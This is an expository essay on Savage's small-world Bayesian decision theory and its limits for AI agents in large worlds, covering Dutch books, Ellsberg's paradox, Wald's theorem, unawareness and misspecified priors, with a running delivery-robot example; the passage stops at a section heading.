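# Should advanced AI agents reason as Bayesians when their world is not small?

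## What is Bayesian reasoning, and what did Savage mean by a small world?

Bayesian decision theory describes how an agent should form beliefs and choose actions under uncertainty. The agent assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, revises those probabilities as evidence arrives, and takes the action with the best result on average. The theory is named after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century English minister behind the rule for revising probabilities. Economists treat it as their standard model of rational choice, and statisticians, philosophers and engineers use it widely. The American statistician Leonard Savage published its best-known foundation in 1954; *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) is the revised edition.

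Researchers now propose the theory for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by choosing one action after another. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems that coordinate AI models and tools, recommends Bayesian control for the layer that selects actions, without changing how the models work internally. But Savage expected people to apply the theory in what he called small worlds, which are decision problems whose relevant states, acts and outcomes an agent can survey in advance. A coding agent with internet access can't do that, and neither can a robot moving around a city. Should such agents reason as Bayesians anyway?

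### The parts of the theory

Savage built the theory from states, outcomes, and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision. An outcome (Savage's word was "consequence") is anything that may happen to the agent. An act assigns an outcome to each state. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has already broken five good eggs into a bowl, and the sixth may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The two states are "good" and "rotten", and each of the three acts has its own pair of outcomes.

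Now take a delivery robot at an old footbridge. It can cross, or it can take a long detour.

| | Bridge is sound | Bridge is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | parcel on time: 10 | robot lost: −100 |
| Detour | parcel late: 4 | parcel late: 4 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much the robot values each outcome. The robot also needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the states before it looks at the bridge. Suppose records of similar bridges lead it to assign 0.9 to "sound" and 0.1 to "weak". The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome there. Crossing has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. The detour has an expected utility of 4, so without further evidence the robot should take the detour.

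But the robot carries a crack detector. The detector sounds an alarm at 80% of weak bridges and, mistakenly, at 10% of sound ones. The robot points it at the bridge and it stays silent. The probability of that reading in each state is its likelihood: 0.2 if the bridge is weak, 0.9 if it is sound. Bayes' rule combines likelihood and prior:

P(weak | silent) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 0.024

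This new probability is the posterior, and replacing the prior with it is called conditioning. The expected utility of crossing is now about 0.976 × 10 − 0.024 × 100 ≈ 7.3, which is higher than the detour's, so the robot crosses. If the alarm had sounded, the posterior for "weak" would have been 0.08 / 0.17, or about 0.47, and crossing would have had an expected utility of about −42. With these utilities, crossing is better than the detour only if the probability of a weak bridge is below about 5.5%.

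The robot could also have decided how to respond to each reading before switching the detector on. It had four possible policies. Always crossing has an expected utility of −1, always taking the detour 4, crossing only on silence 6.78, and crossing only on an alarm −3.78. The best policy leads to the same acts as waiting for the reading and then conditioning on it. Savage relied on this equivalence when he treated a whole chain of decisions as one decision, the choice of a policy.

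### What Savage proved

The robot could base its prior on bridge records. Such records often don't exist, and Savage wanted a theory that works without them. He started from preferences among acts, without assuming any numbers, and asked what conditions those preferences must meet for probabilities and utilities to be derived from them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists Savage's axioms. The agent must rank all acts, and the ranking must be transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Under the "sure-thing principle", states in which two acts lead to the same outcome make no difference to which act the agent prefers. If the robot's parcel will arrive late by either route whenever the depot is shut, the robot can ignore that case when comparing the routes. Another axiom makes the value of an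 outcome independent of the state it occurs in, and another keeps the size of a prize from affecting which event the agent would rather bet on. The remaining, more technical axioms require that the agent not be indifferent between all acts, and that the states can be divided finely enough to measure small differences in probability.

Savage proved that an agent whose preferences meet these axioms acts as if it had one probability distribution over states and one utility function over outcomes, and always chose the act with the highest expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. The proof derives beliefs from choices, roughly in the way that we can infer that someone thinks heads is more likely if they would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize.

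The words "as if" matter because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the derived probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. A program with no probabilities in its code could satisfy the axioms.

The axioms also don't settle which prior to have. A second robot that started at 50–50 would, after the same silent reading, put about 18% on "weak" and take the detour. Both robots satisfy every axiom. Savage accepted this. On his "personalistic" view, probability measures a particular individual's confidence, and two reasonable individuals with the same evidence may differ. Whether an agent must satisfy the axioms in every world, small or large, is a separate dispute.

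### "Look before you leap"

Just before he discusses small worlds, Savage reduces a chain of decisions to the choice of one policy. He compares this way of deciding to the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasts it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its logical extreme, he writes, the first proverb would require a person to consider every conceivable policy for the rest of life, in every detail and against every unknown state of the world, and choose one now. He calls this "utterly ridiculous", and a few lines later "preposterous if carried to extremes", because the task is "not even remotely resembled by human possibility". He adds that nobody can plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

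Savage's famous words were about an impossible feat of planning. Writers often report something stronger. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), for example, says he called it "ridiculous" to apply expected utility under uncertainty, as opposed to risk. Savage does not claim this in the passage. He goes on to defend "Look before you leap" as the proper subject of his book, because crossing bridges as one comes to them means attending only to a world small enough for that principle to work. Elsewhere in the book, he holds that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. The small world was his practical substitute for one grand decision about how to live, which he objected to mostly because no person could make it.

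A computer can plan further ahead than a person can, but its planning is still limited because each additional yes-or-no reading doubles the number of histories the robot must plan for. Thirty readings produce over a billion histories. Savage considered this kind of planning infeasible even for chess, which has known rules and a finite number of positions.

The economist Ken Binmore has done the most to keep the distinction in use. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, Binmore (2007) uses the proverbs as definitions. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. In later work he adds an account of where priors come from. A person imagines each course that events might take and asks what she would believe after it. These imagined judgments usually clash, so she adjusts them, giving up the ones she trusts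 least, until they fit together. A single prior will then reproduce them all by Bayes' rule. She therefore derives her prior from these judgments, and conditioning on what happens only recovers the judgment she has already made for that case.

Suppose the robot's designers expect an alarm 17% of the time, and would put the probability that the bridge is weak at 2% after silence and 30% after an alarm. Those judgments imply an overall probability of 0.83 × 0.02 + 0.17 × 0.30, or about 7%. If they also believe that 10% of such bridges are weak, their judgments conflict and they must revise at least one. On Binmore's reading, a small world is one in which a person can resolve such conflicts in advance for everything that might happen, so that no later event forces her to start again.

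Some of this is in Savage. He wanted the axioms "to police my own decisions for consistency", and he describes people who notice that their opinions contradict each other and give up the ones they feel "unsure" about to keep the ones they feel "sure" about. He complains that his theory offers no guidance on how to do this. But the passage with the proverbs is about choosing a plan and does not mention priors. The account of priors is Binmore's plausible reconstruction, and Savage's phrase "utterly ridiculous" should not be cited as support for it.

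### Choosing a small world

Savage's small world is made from a larger one by ignoring some distinctions between states, so that each small-world state groups together states of the larger world and none is left out. For example, a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 4,096 possible states. If only one of the eggs is brown and the small world describes only that egg, it has two states, and "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 states of the larger world. Savage admitted that he could not formulate criteria for selecting small worlds. He thought the selection might be a matter of judgment and experience, about which nobody could state complete and sharp principles.

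A small world simplifies outcomes in the same way. What it treats as a definite outcome is a gamble in the large world. Savage imagines a man named Jones deciding whether to buy a convertible. The value of owning the car depends on whether Jones gets his holiday in the sun, whether someone in his family falls ill and whether prices rise.

From this Savage derived that an agent's preferences can satisfy every axiom within a small world and still yield the wrong probabilities. Suppose the robot's parcel is medicine, that bridges weaken in floods, and that people need the medicine more in a flood. Delivering it is then worth 30 more than not delivering it when the bridge is weak, but only 10 more when the bridge is sound. In the larger world, the probability that the bridge is weak is 0.1. But Savage's formula weights each state's probability by how much more delivery is worth than non-delivery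 in that state. If the robot bets on the state of the bridge with delivery as the prize, its choices will therefore imply a probability for "weak" of (0.1 × 30) / (0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10) = 0.25. Savage called a small world with this defect a "pseudo-microcosm". He felt that the danger of being misled by one was remote, but he saw "ground for caution" because he could find no usable test for it.

In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) looked for conditions under which a decision-maker with an incomplete list of possibilities still chooses as a fully aware one would. It does so if what happens inside its model is probabilistically independent of what happens outside it, and if the total value is either the sum of the inside and outside values or that sum plus a fixed multiple of their product. With a plain sum, independence is unnecessary. The robot can therefore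 ignore tomorrow's football results but not floods. However, an agent cannot check whether the possibilities in its model are independent of others it has never thought of.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests regarding intelligence, broadly, as a general ability to specify a realistic set of states. An act is dominated when some other act does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. An agent that considers too few states will dismiss acts as dominated when they are not. If the robot's table left out "weak", for example, the detour would look pointless. Considering too many states will lead the agent to keep acts it ought to discard, because some far-fetched state favours them.

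In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a language model read a one-page description of a small world, a simulated coding agent's task with 46 reachable states, and estimated the probabilities of each move's results. A plan computed from those estimates took 29.94 minutes per task, the same as a plan computed from the true probabilities. When a model chose the moves directly, tasks took 32.96 minutes with quick judgment and 32.21 after reasoning, though the reasoned choices came from an older model. The list of states was sufficient by design, so the experiment does not test how well a model could choose a small world by drawing up such a list itself.

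### Three ways a world can be large

Some gaps in a small world are easy to fix. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, Savage's remedy is to split each of the two states according to whether it would, which gives four states. In *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, Drechsler (2012) identifies three kinds of uncertainty that do not fit a small world: uncertainty about what an act leads to in a given state, as in the cook's case, the lack of a unique probability distribution, and an incomplete list of states. Even where Savage's remedy removes the first kind, the other two remain. Research on AI adds a difficulty that Drechsler's classification does not include, which is the agent's limited size.

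An agent may be able to list everything that could happen and still have no basis for saying how likely any of it is. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives an example in which a software agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay either 1 or nothing. Before every pull, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the chance of a payout to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 on one machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the other. The agent knows these ranges, but it can't use past pulls to predict the next one. A Bayesian agent can still assign each machine a probability, such as the midpoint of its range, but it is disputed whether the agent has any reason to prefer that number to another.

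Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all, which is different from thinking it improbable. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson define an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An agent can therefore be unaware of a possibility because she has forgotten it or because she lacks the concepts for it. In an example modelled on an Australian episode of the 1920s, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who wonders whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth might fail to eat the cactus, but not that it might become a pest and eat native plants.

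The worry about unforeseen possibilities is nearly as old as Bayes' rule. *Large Worlds* (2017) quotes Richard Price, who wrote the appendix to Bayes' essay, on a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun go down and has no idea whether it will return. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) gives an AI version, in which an agent that learns by trial and error reaches states missing from its model and has to extend its value estimates to them. Bayes' rule doesn't help there, because it only redistributes probability among states already in the model. One common patch is to add a catch-all state labelled "none of the above", but according to a passage quoted in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), its consequence is very ill-defined, so the agent cannot specify what its actions would lead to in that state.

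*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on AI risk, distinguishes Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list events but cannot assign them probabilities, from "radical uncertainty", a worse condition in which they cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. It places frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, under radical uncertainty.

Even if the list of states is complete and the probabilities are well grounded, an agent can be too small for its world, because it must still do the computing. Savage noted that his ideal person cannot be uncertain about any mathematical question that logic can decide, and could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. No machine can do this for every such question, since each has finite memory and time.

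An agent that is part of the world it reasons about has a further problem. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) represents this situation mathematically as an unbounded environment whose own dynamics can run an AI agent within a finite portion of its states. The environment is always larger than the agent, so a model of the whole would have to fit inside one of its parts. The model would also have to describe the agent's own deliberation. This breaks one of the separations on which Savage's theory rests, because his states are the features of the world that the agent does not control.

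## Why might a rational agent have to be Bayesian in any world?

Savage restricted his theory to small worlds, but many economists who cite him apply it without that restriction. According to *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler 2004), economists usually put everything that could ever matter into the description of a state, give the agent a prior over all such states, and treat every problem of learning as conditioning. The usual argument that a rational agent must reason this way uses Savage's axioms. Two other arguments, one about betting and one about statistical decisions, seem to support the same conclusion. All three are mathematically sound, but each starts from a list of possible states, and none determines which prior the agent should have.

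### The Dutch book argument

Suppose the delivery robot at the footbridge trades tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. It will buy or sell a ticket at a price equal to its probability for the statement. It assigns 0.9 to "the bridge is sound" and 0.2 to "the bridge is weak". A bookie sells it both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one of them pays out, so the robot loses ten cents whether the bridge is sound or weak. If it had assigned 0.7 and 0.2, the bookie would have bought both tickets from it for 90 cents and collected $1.

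A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem that anyone whose betting prices break the axioms of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

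A version of the argument with bets at two different times supports conditioning. If the crack detector stays silent, Bayes' rule lowers the robot's probability for "weak" from 0.1 to 0.024. Suppose the robot plans to ignore silence and stay at 0.1, and the bookie knows it. Before the reading, the bookie pays the robot $2.41 for a ticket worth $100 if the bridge is weak, with the deal cancelled if there is an alarm. After silence, the bookie sells the ticket back for $10, so the robot loses $7.59 on the two trades. To make the robot lose after an alarm as well, the bookie sells it another ticket before the reading, for $8.30, that pays $10 if the detector stays silent. In total, the robot loses $5.89 after silence and $8.30 after an alarm.

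Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, points out that theorems of this kind need non-trivial assumptions about what evidence the agent might acquire. Here the robot has to know that the detector will either stay silent or sound. If the detector shows an undocumented error code, the robot has no planned response, and the bookie's scheme gives it no reason to prefer one response to another.

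The robot may never suffer the sure loss, because it can decline to bet or may never meet a bookie. A generous bookie could even use the same faulty prices to give it a sure profit. The argument also depends on what *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle, that an agent should value two bets together at the sum of their separate prices. The loss is better treated as a sign that the robot's prices are faulty. Richard Pettigrew presents these arguments as being about the role of beliefs in guiding decisions, and the robot would be making a mistake by valuing a guaranteed dollar at $1.10 even if no bookie exploited it.

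But the two tickets together are guaranteed to pay a dollar only if "sound" and "weak" cover every case. Suppose a flood has carried the bridge away and neither ticket pays. The robot with the faulty prices of 0.7 and 0.2, which sold both tickets, keeps its 90 cents, while a coherent robot that bought both for $1 loses the dollar. Avoiding Dutch books keeps an agent from contradicting itself about the possibilities on its list, which is useful in any world, but does not protect it against possibilities missing from the list.

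### The sure-thing principle

Savage's axioms include the sure-thing principle, under which an agent choosing between two acts ignores states in which both have the same outcome. Daniel Ellsberg devised a test of it in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Each bet pays $1 or nothing.

| Bet on | If the ball is red | If it is blue | If it is yellow |
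|---|---|---|---|
| Red | wins | loses | loses |
| Blue | loses | wins | loses |
| Not red | loses | wins | wins |
| Not blue | wins | loses | wins |

Someone who is wary of unknown odds will prefer "red" to "blue", and "not red" to "not blue". But if you cover the yellow column, the "not red" row matches the "blue" row, and the "not blue" row matches the "red" row. The two bets in each comparison pay the same on yellow, so by the sure-thing principle anyone who prefers "red" to "blue" must also prefer "not blue" to "not red". No probabilities fit the wary person's choices, since they would have to make red both more and less likely than blue.

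Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, think it reasonable to ask for a full ranking of bets on this urn. It has three natural states and eight possible bets, and anyone can check which colour was drawn. They object to the axioms mainly where a theorist has to construct the states. Ellsberg's other experiment has two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The agent chooses an urn and a colour, so she has only four bets to choose from. To apply the sure-thing principle, we need states that specify what both urns would yield, which gives four states and sixteen conceivable bets. The argument depends on the event that the two urns would yield different colours, but the agent never learns whether that event occurred because she draws from only one urn.

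Many practical decisions have the same structure. The robot learns what happens on the bridge or on the detour, but never both. Gilboa and colleagues call it an "implicit axiom" of Savage's model that states can represent all uncertainty. This assumption is harmless by itself, but it becomes demanding once the agent must also rank every conceivable act.

Gaps in the list cause a different problem. In the earlier example, the robot could ignore the case in which the depot is shut, because the parcel would be late by either route. Suppose the robot has never considered that a shut depot also means nobody will come to pull it out of the river. The two routes then seem to have the same outcome when they don't. The sure-thing principle may still be a good rule for comparing acts, but the robot can't tell when it applies.

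### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald compared decision rules, which are policies like the robot's four, by their performance. One rule dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. We can calculate the average performance of each of the robot's policies from the detector's error rates.

| Policy | Bridge is sound | Bridge is weak | Best if P(weak) is |
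|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 10 | −100 | below 0.7% |
| Cross only on silence | 9.4 | −16.8 | 0.7% to 21% |
| Always detour | 4 | 4 | above 21% |
| Cross only on an alarm | 4.6 | −79.2 | (never) |

Crossing only on silence dominates crossing only on an alarm. Each of the other three policies is best under some prior, which we can show geometrically. If we plot each policy as a point, with its utility on a sound bridge along one axis and its utility on a weak bridge along the other, and add the points the robot can reach by choosing between policies at random, we get a convex shape. Undominated policies lie on its upper-right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the odds at which the policy it touches is best.

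Duanmu and Roy (2016) state in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that if there are finitely many states and all losses are finite, every undominated rule is Bayesian, meaning that it minimizes expected loss for some prior. Conversely, any rule that is Bayesian for a prior giving every state some weight is undominated. This correspondence can fail when the state is a continuous quantity, such as the exact strength of the bridge. Under some further conditions, undominated rules are then limits of Bayesian rules, but Charles Stein showed that such limits can be dominated.

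Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, restore the match without those conditions by allowing priors with infinitesimal weights, which are above zero but smaller than any positive real number. Roughly, a rule is then undominated exactly when it is Bayesian for a prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal weight.

"Every state" here means every state the statistician included in the problem, and infinitesimals don't help with states that were left out. If we add a state in which a flood has removed the bridge's deck, the detector finds no cracks and stays silent. A robot that crosses when the detector is silent then falls into the river, while one that crosses only on an alarm takes the detour and survives. No prior could justify crossing only on an alarm in the original problem, but that policy is now undominated, and it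 is the best one for a robot that assigns 90% to "sound" and 10% to "missing".

Wald's theorem is still the most convincing of these arguments, because it needs neither a bookie nor a ranking of imaginary bets. It also applies, to some extent, to several decisions taken together. Suppose a firm has two such robots at the same bridge and adds up their utilities. If one always crosses and the other always takes the detour, each policy is undominated on its own, but together they score 14 on a sound bridge and −96 on a weak one. If both crossed only on silence, they would score 18.8 and −33.6. To avoid this kind of waste, the firm has to make both choices as if from one prior. But a foolish prior would also satisfy the theorem.

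### Coherent but unreasonable

Gilboa and colleagues describe a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he conditions on the result and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognize the importance of his ideas. No evidence will change his mind, because he gives zero probability to being wrong about himself, and conditioning can't raise a probability of zero. Yet his preferences may satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so satisfying the axioms is not sufficient for rationality.

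Gilboa and colleagues also argue that being Bayesian isn't necessary for rationality. They imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", where you don't even know what discipline the words come from but must give the probability that all cydophines are abordites. More than one answer seems neutral. You could say 50%, or you could divide the matter into four possibilities (all cydophines are abordites, all abordites are cydophines, the two classes are disjoint, or they are logically independent) and give each 25%. The axioms permit any number, but the three economists think it irrational to choose one and then behave as if there were good reason for it. They make the same point about a health official who must decide on a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, at unknown rates, and who will have to face bereaved parents either way.

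If the states include everything, an agent cannot solve the problem of choosing a prior by gathering evidence first. Any evidence that could guide the choice is already part of the description of the states, so the agent needs a prior from before it had that evidence. Gilboa and colleagues do not object to assigning probabilities over a limited set of states, especially when the agent has met similar problems before, a position close to Savage's.

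Outside a small world, an agent might give up completeness, the requirement to rank every pair of acts. Gilboa and colleagues observe that axioms such as transitivity help an agent to reason from some preferences to others, whereas completeness requires it to have a preference without helping it form one. An agent that drops completeness needs a default, such as leaving things as they are. Alternatively, an agent can keep completeness, drop the sure-thing principle and guard against the worst case. Gilboa and colleagues admit that neither course is perfectly rational.

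The student example settles whether being Bayesian is sufficient for rationality. The argument about whether it is necessary is weaker, because it relies on an intuition about which beliefs are justified and because the official still has to decide whether to approve the vaccine.

### "Inaction is a choice"

Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment, replies in *Knightian uncertainty* (2014) that declining a bet, stalling and gathering more information are all acts with consequences, and an agent has to weigh them against the others. Bayesians often add that whatever the agent does implies some weighting of the possibilities, which is true only in a loose sense. A robot that crosses on silence could have any prior between 0.7% and 21%, and the choices of someone wary of Ellsberg's urn fit no single prior.

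Soares also denies that doubt about one's own probabilities is a special kind of uncertainty. An agent with rough probabilities should widen its error bars, expect its beliefs to change and look for more information, and a Bayesian can do all of this. It can also give some weight to "something I have not thought of" and ask whether surprises tend to make bridges more or less dangerous. It can express caution in its utilities. Soares would take a sure $100 over a gamble that pays $101 on 999 rolls of a thousand-sided die and costs $898 on the other, because the loss hurts more than the extra dollars help.

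Soares contrasts this with a worst-case rule, using two boxes and an agent that has no probability for which one it faces. In both boxes, drawer A holds a gamble that loses $1,000 in 99% of cases, but its prize is large enough that the average gain is $3 in the first box and $5 in the second. Drawer B holds a sure $2 in the first box and $10 in the second. If the agent compares the drawers by their lower average, it chooses A, for $3 rather than $2, and almost always loses $1,000. The example shows that worst-case reasoning about one kind of uncertainty doesn't make an agent careful about ordinary risks. It is less damaging than it looks, though, because this agent could also build its dislike of large losses into its utilities.

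The weight on "something I have not thought of" is a harder problem for Soares, because the robot can't specify what crossing would lead to in a state it can't describe. At best, it can guess what crossing would be worth there.

### Decision trees that grow

Hammond (2026) builds a theory around such guesses in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*. A decision tree is a diagram whose branches represent choices and chance events. The full tree for a game of chess is too large to analyse, so a player has to cut it off somewhere. At each cut, Hammond's agent estimates the value of the missing part as a single number. It then works backwards from these numbers to the best present move, using expected values in the usual way. Chess programs do something similar when they score positions they haven't played out to the end.

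The decision tree can also gain branches that the agent did not foresee, in which case Hammond calls it "enlivened". In the *Odyssey*, Circe enlivens Odysseus's tree in stages as she advises him about the Sirens. In a more practical example, an agency planning to deepen a village well realizes that this could lower the water table under neighbouring villages.

After each decision, Hammond's agent discards the branches it can no longer reach, adds whatever it has since noticed to the rest of the tree, and makes the best choice at the start of the new tree. Unlike most theories of unawareness, Hammond's does not assume a universal state space, perhaps visible only to the theorist, that contains everything the agent might come to consider. The main result, which Hammond (2025) states in an earlier version of the paper, is that the conditions that characterize Bayesian rationality in ordinary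 finite trees also do so in enlivened trees that the agent has cut short.

An agent can therefore maximize expected value at each step in a world it can't survey. But it is no longer a Bayesian agent in the full sense, because it adds possibilities when it enriches its decision tree, and conditioning can only eliminate them. How well it chooses also depends on the values it assigns where it cuts off the tree. A chess program can check these values against many finished games, but an agent facing something unprecedented has no such record.

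### Propositions or models?

In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts part of Soares's case, granting that the label "Knightian uncertainty" misleadingly suggests something irreducible. But in 2024 Ngo raised a more basic objection. Bayesians assign probabilities to propositions, which are either true or false, but Ngo thinks good reasoning mostly uses models, which can be closer to the truth or further from it.

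The proposition that the Earth is a sphere is roughly true, but it implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the centre, which would rule out mountains. Within a spherical model of the Earth, the claim about distances is exactly right, and the model is useful for astronomy but not for finding somewhere to ski. Ngo would therefore judge the model as a whole.

Ngo adds that most scientific work consists of building models, and that Bayesianism offers almost no help with this. One bit of evidence rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one bit towards unifying quantum physics with general relativity, physicists would have finished long ago. Ngo concludes that Bayesianism is a special case. It suits problems that are very nearly small worlds, in which people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses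 and exactly one of them is exactly true.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that degrees of truth don't help. If someone tells you a shop is 500 metres away, you may want to know how far off the figure could be, and the answer is in metres, not in degrees of truth. If the meaning of a word such as "large" depends on context, a Bayesian listener can treat the speaker's meaning as an unknown and infer it from the evidence. Bayesians can also compare whole models by how well each one predicts.

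Ngo answered that there may be no definite meaning to infer. A friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years may never have considered whether people who uploaded their minds to computers would count as extinct. Wentworth responded that an unknown in a Bayesian model may stay uncertain even when the agent knows every physical fact. In a simple model of a gas, for example, knowing the velocities of all the particles still leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature.

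Wentworth has the stronger argument about truth, since a Bayesian robot can use a model that is only approximately right. But Wentworth agrees that Bayesianism by itself gives little or no guidance on how to build models, and building them is much of the task in a large world. The robot can still compare its models by Bayes' rule. If they are all approximations, however, it will be dividing its probability among false hypotheses.

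## What happens to a Bayesian learner when the truth is not among its hypotheses?

A Bayesian learner starts with a hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the world that it gives some prior probability. If the true description is in that class, the learning problem is realizable. The prior then has a grain of truth, meaning it gives the truth a probability above zero, however small. Otherwise the prior is misspecified. The robot with the crack detector had a realizable problem, because its bridge was either sound or weak and it had considered both. In a large world, its designers can't assume that its hypothesis class includes the true description.

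### Learning with a grain of truth

Suppose the robot must predict each morning whether a drawbridge will be up or down, and the bridge follows a fixed timetable. The robot considers many timetables, gives the right one a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and always predicts whichever position it considers more likely. Whenever it is wrong, it had given the actual position a probability of at most one half. Each mistake therefore at least halves the probability that its prior assigns to the whole record so far. But that probability can't fall below 1 in 1,000, because the true timetable fits the record perfectly. Ten halvings would take it lower, so the robot can never make more than nine mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this argument for any sequence that involves no chance.

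In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem that also covers worlds with chance in them. It requires that every event with a positive true probability also have a positive probability under the learner's prior, a condition called absolute continuity. A grain of truth is enough to meet this condition. With probability 1, the learner's forecasts then converge to the true probabilities, both for the next observation and for every event in the whole future. For example, if all ravens are black, a learner with a grain of truth approaches certainty of this as it keeps seeing black ravens.

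According to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), absolute continuity is essentially necessary for convergence this strong, but a learner can forecast the near future well without it. Suppose a coin lands heads 65% of the time, and the learner spreads its prior smoothly over every bias between 0 and 1. Its prior gives zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.65, so the theorem does not apply. In QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, two simulated learners of this kind see the same 600 flips of this coin. One starts by expecting heads 11% of the time and the other 89%, and both end up with forecasts close to 65%. They still differ by 23 percentage points on the probability of some events further in the future.

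Even an agent whose prior contains a grain of truth learns only about the path it follows. Suppose the robot has to make its trip past the footbridge many times, without a detector. One crossing would settle whether the bridge holds, but losing the robot would end the deliveries. If the robot starts out 70% sure that the bridge is weak, crossing on all N trips has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10N − 0.7 × 100, or 3N − 70. Taking the detour every time is worth 4N, which is higher for every N, so the robot will never cross. Its forecasts about the detour can become perfect, but it will never learn whether the bridge is sound, and if it is, the robot gives up 6 units of utility on every trip.

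Bayesian agents do explore when their priors make it worthwhile. With the original 10% for "weak", crossing would be worth 9N − 10, so the robot would try the bridge if it had at least three trips to make. But nothing in the theorem ensures that a prior will make the right experiments worthwhile. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) reports the same problem for agents that learn about one another. Even if an agent's prior contains a grain of truth, acting optimally by that prior may never teach it to act optimally in its actual environment.

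### The closest false hypothesis

The statistician Robert Berk studied what happens without a grain of truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up on a particular set of hypotheses, those closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the truth gives each outcome x a probability p(x), and a hypothesis gives it q(x), the divergence is

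D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a hypothesis from the true distribution is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. Conditioning on each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by their likelihood ratio. On average, this moves the logarithm of the odds by the difference between their divergences, in favour of the hypothesis closer to the truth. Over many observations, the odds come to favour that hypothesis overwhelmingly, even if it is far from the truth.

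Suppose the footbridge is missing some bolts. This fault is not among the robot's hypotheses, and it would drop the robot into the river. The detector sounds an alarm on 40% of readings at such a bridge, while the robot expects alarms on 10% of readings if the bridge is sound and 80% if it is weak. With natural logarithms, the divergences are:

- for "sound", 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.311
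- for "weak", 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.382

"Sound" is closer by about 0.071 per reading. If the robot takes 100 independent readings and gets 40 alarms, the evidence favours "sound" by about 1,170 to 1. With prior odds of 9 to 1, the robot becomes more than 99.99% sure that the bridge is sound, so it crosses and is lost.

The closest hypothesis led the robot to a bad decision because the divergence measures only how well a hypothesis predicts the readings, not what the robot stands to lose by acting on it. The other false hypothesis, "weak", predicted the readings worse but would have kept the robot out of the river. A statistician looking at the data would notice that 40 alarms are far too many for a sound bridge and far too few for a weak one. But conditioning compares the hypotheses only with one another, so the robot grows more confident in "sound" even though neither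 hypothesis fits the data.

Berk's set can contain several hypotheses, and he gave an example in which the posterior never converges. Suppose a learner thinks a coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, but the coin is fair, so both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. If heads are ahead by five, the learner's odds on 75% are 3⁵, or 243 to 1. Eventually tails will be ahead by five, and the learner will be just as sure of 25%. It will keep switching between the two forever.

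*Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) later gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses closest to the truth, for much larger classes of hypotheses. These theorems assume that the observations come from one fixed distribution.

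### A coin that lands in runs
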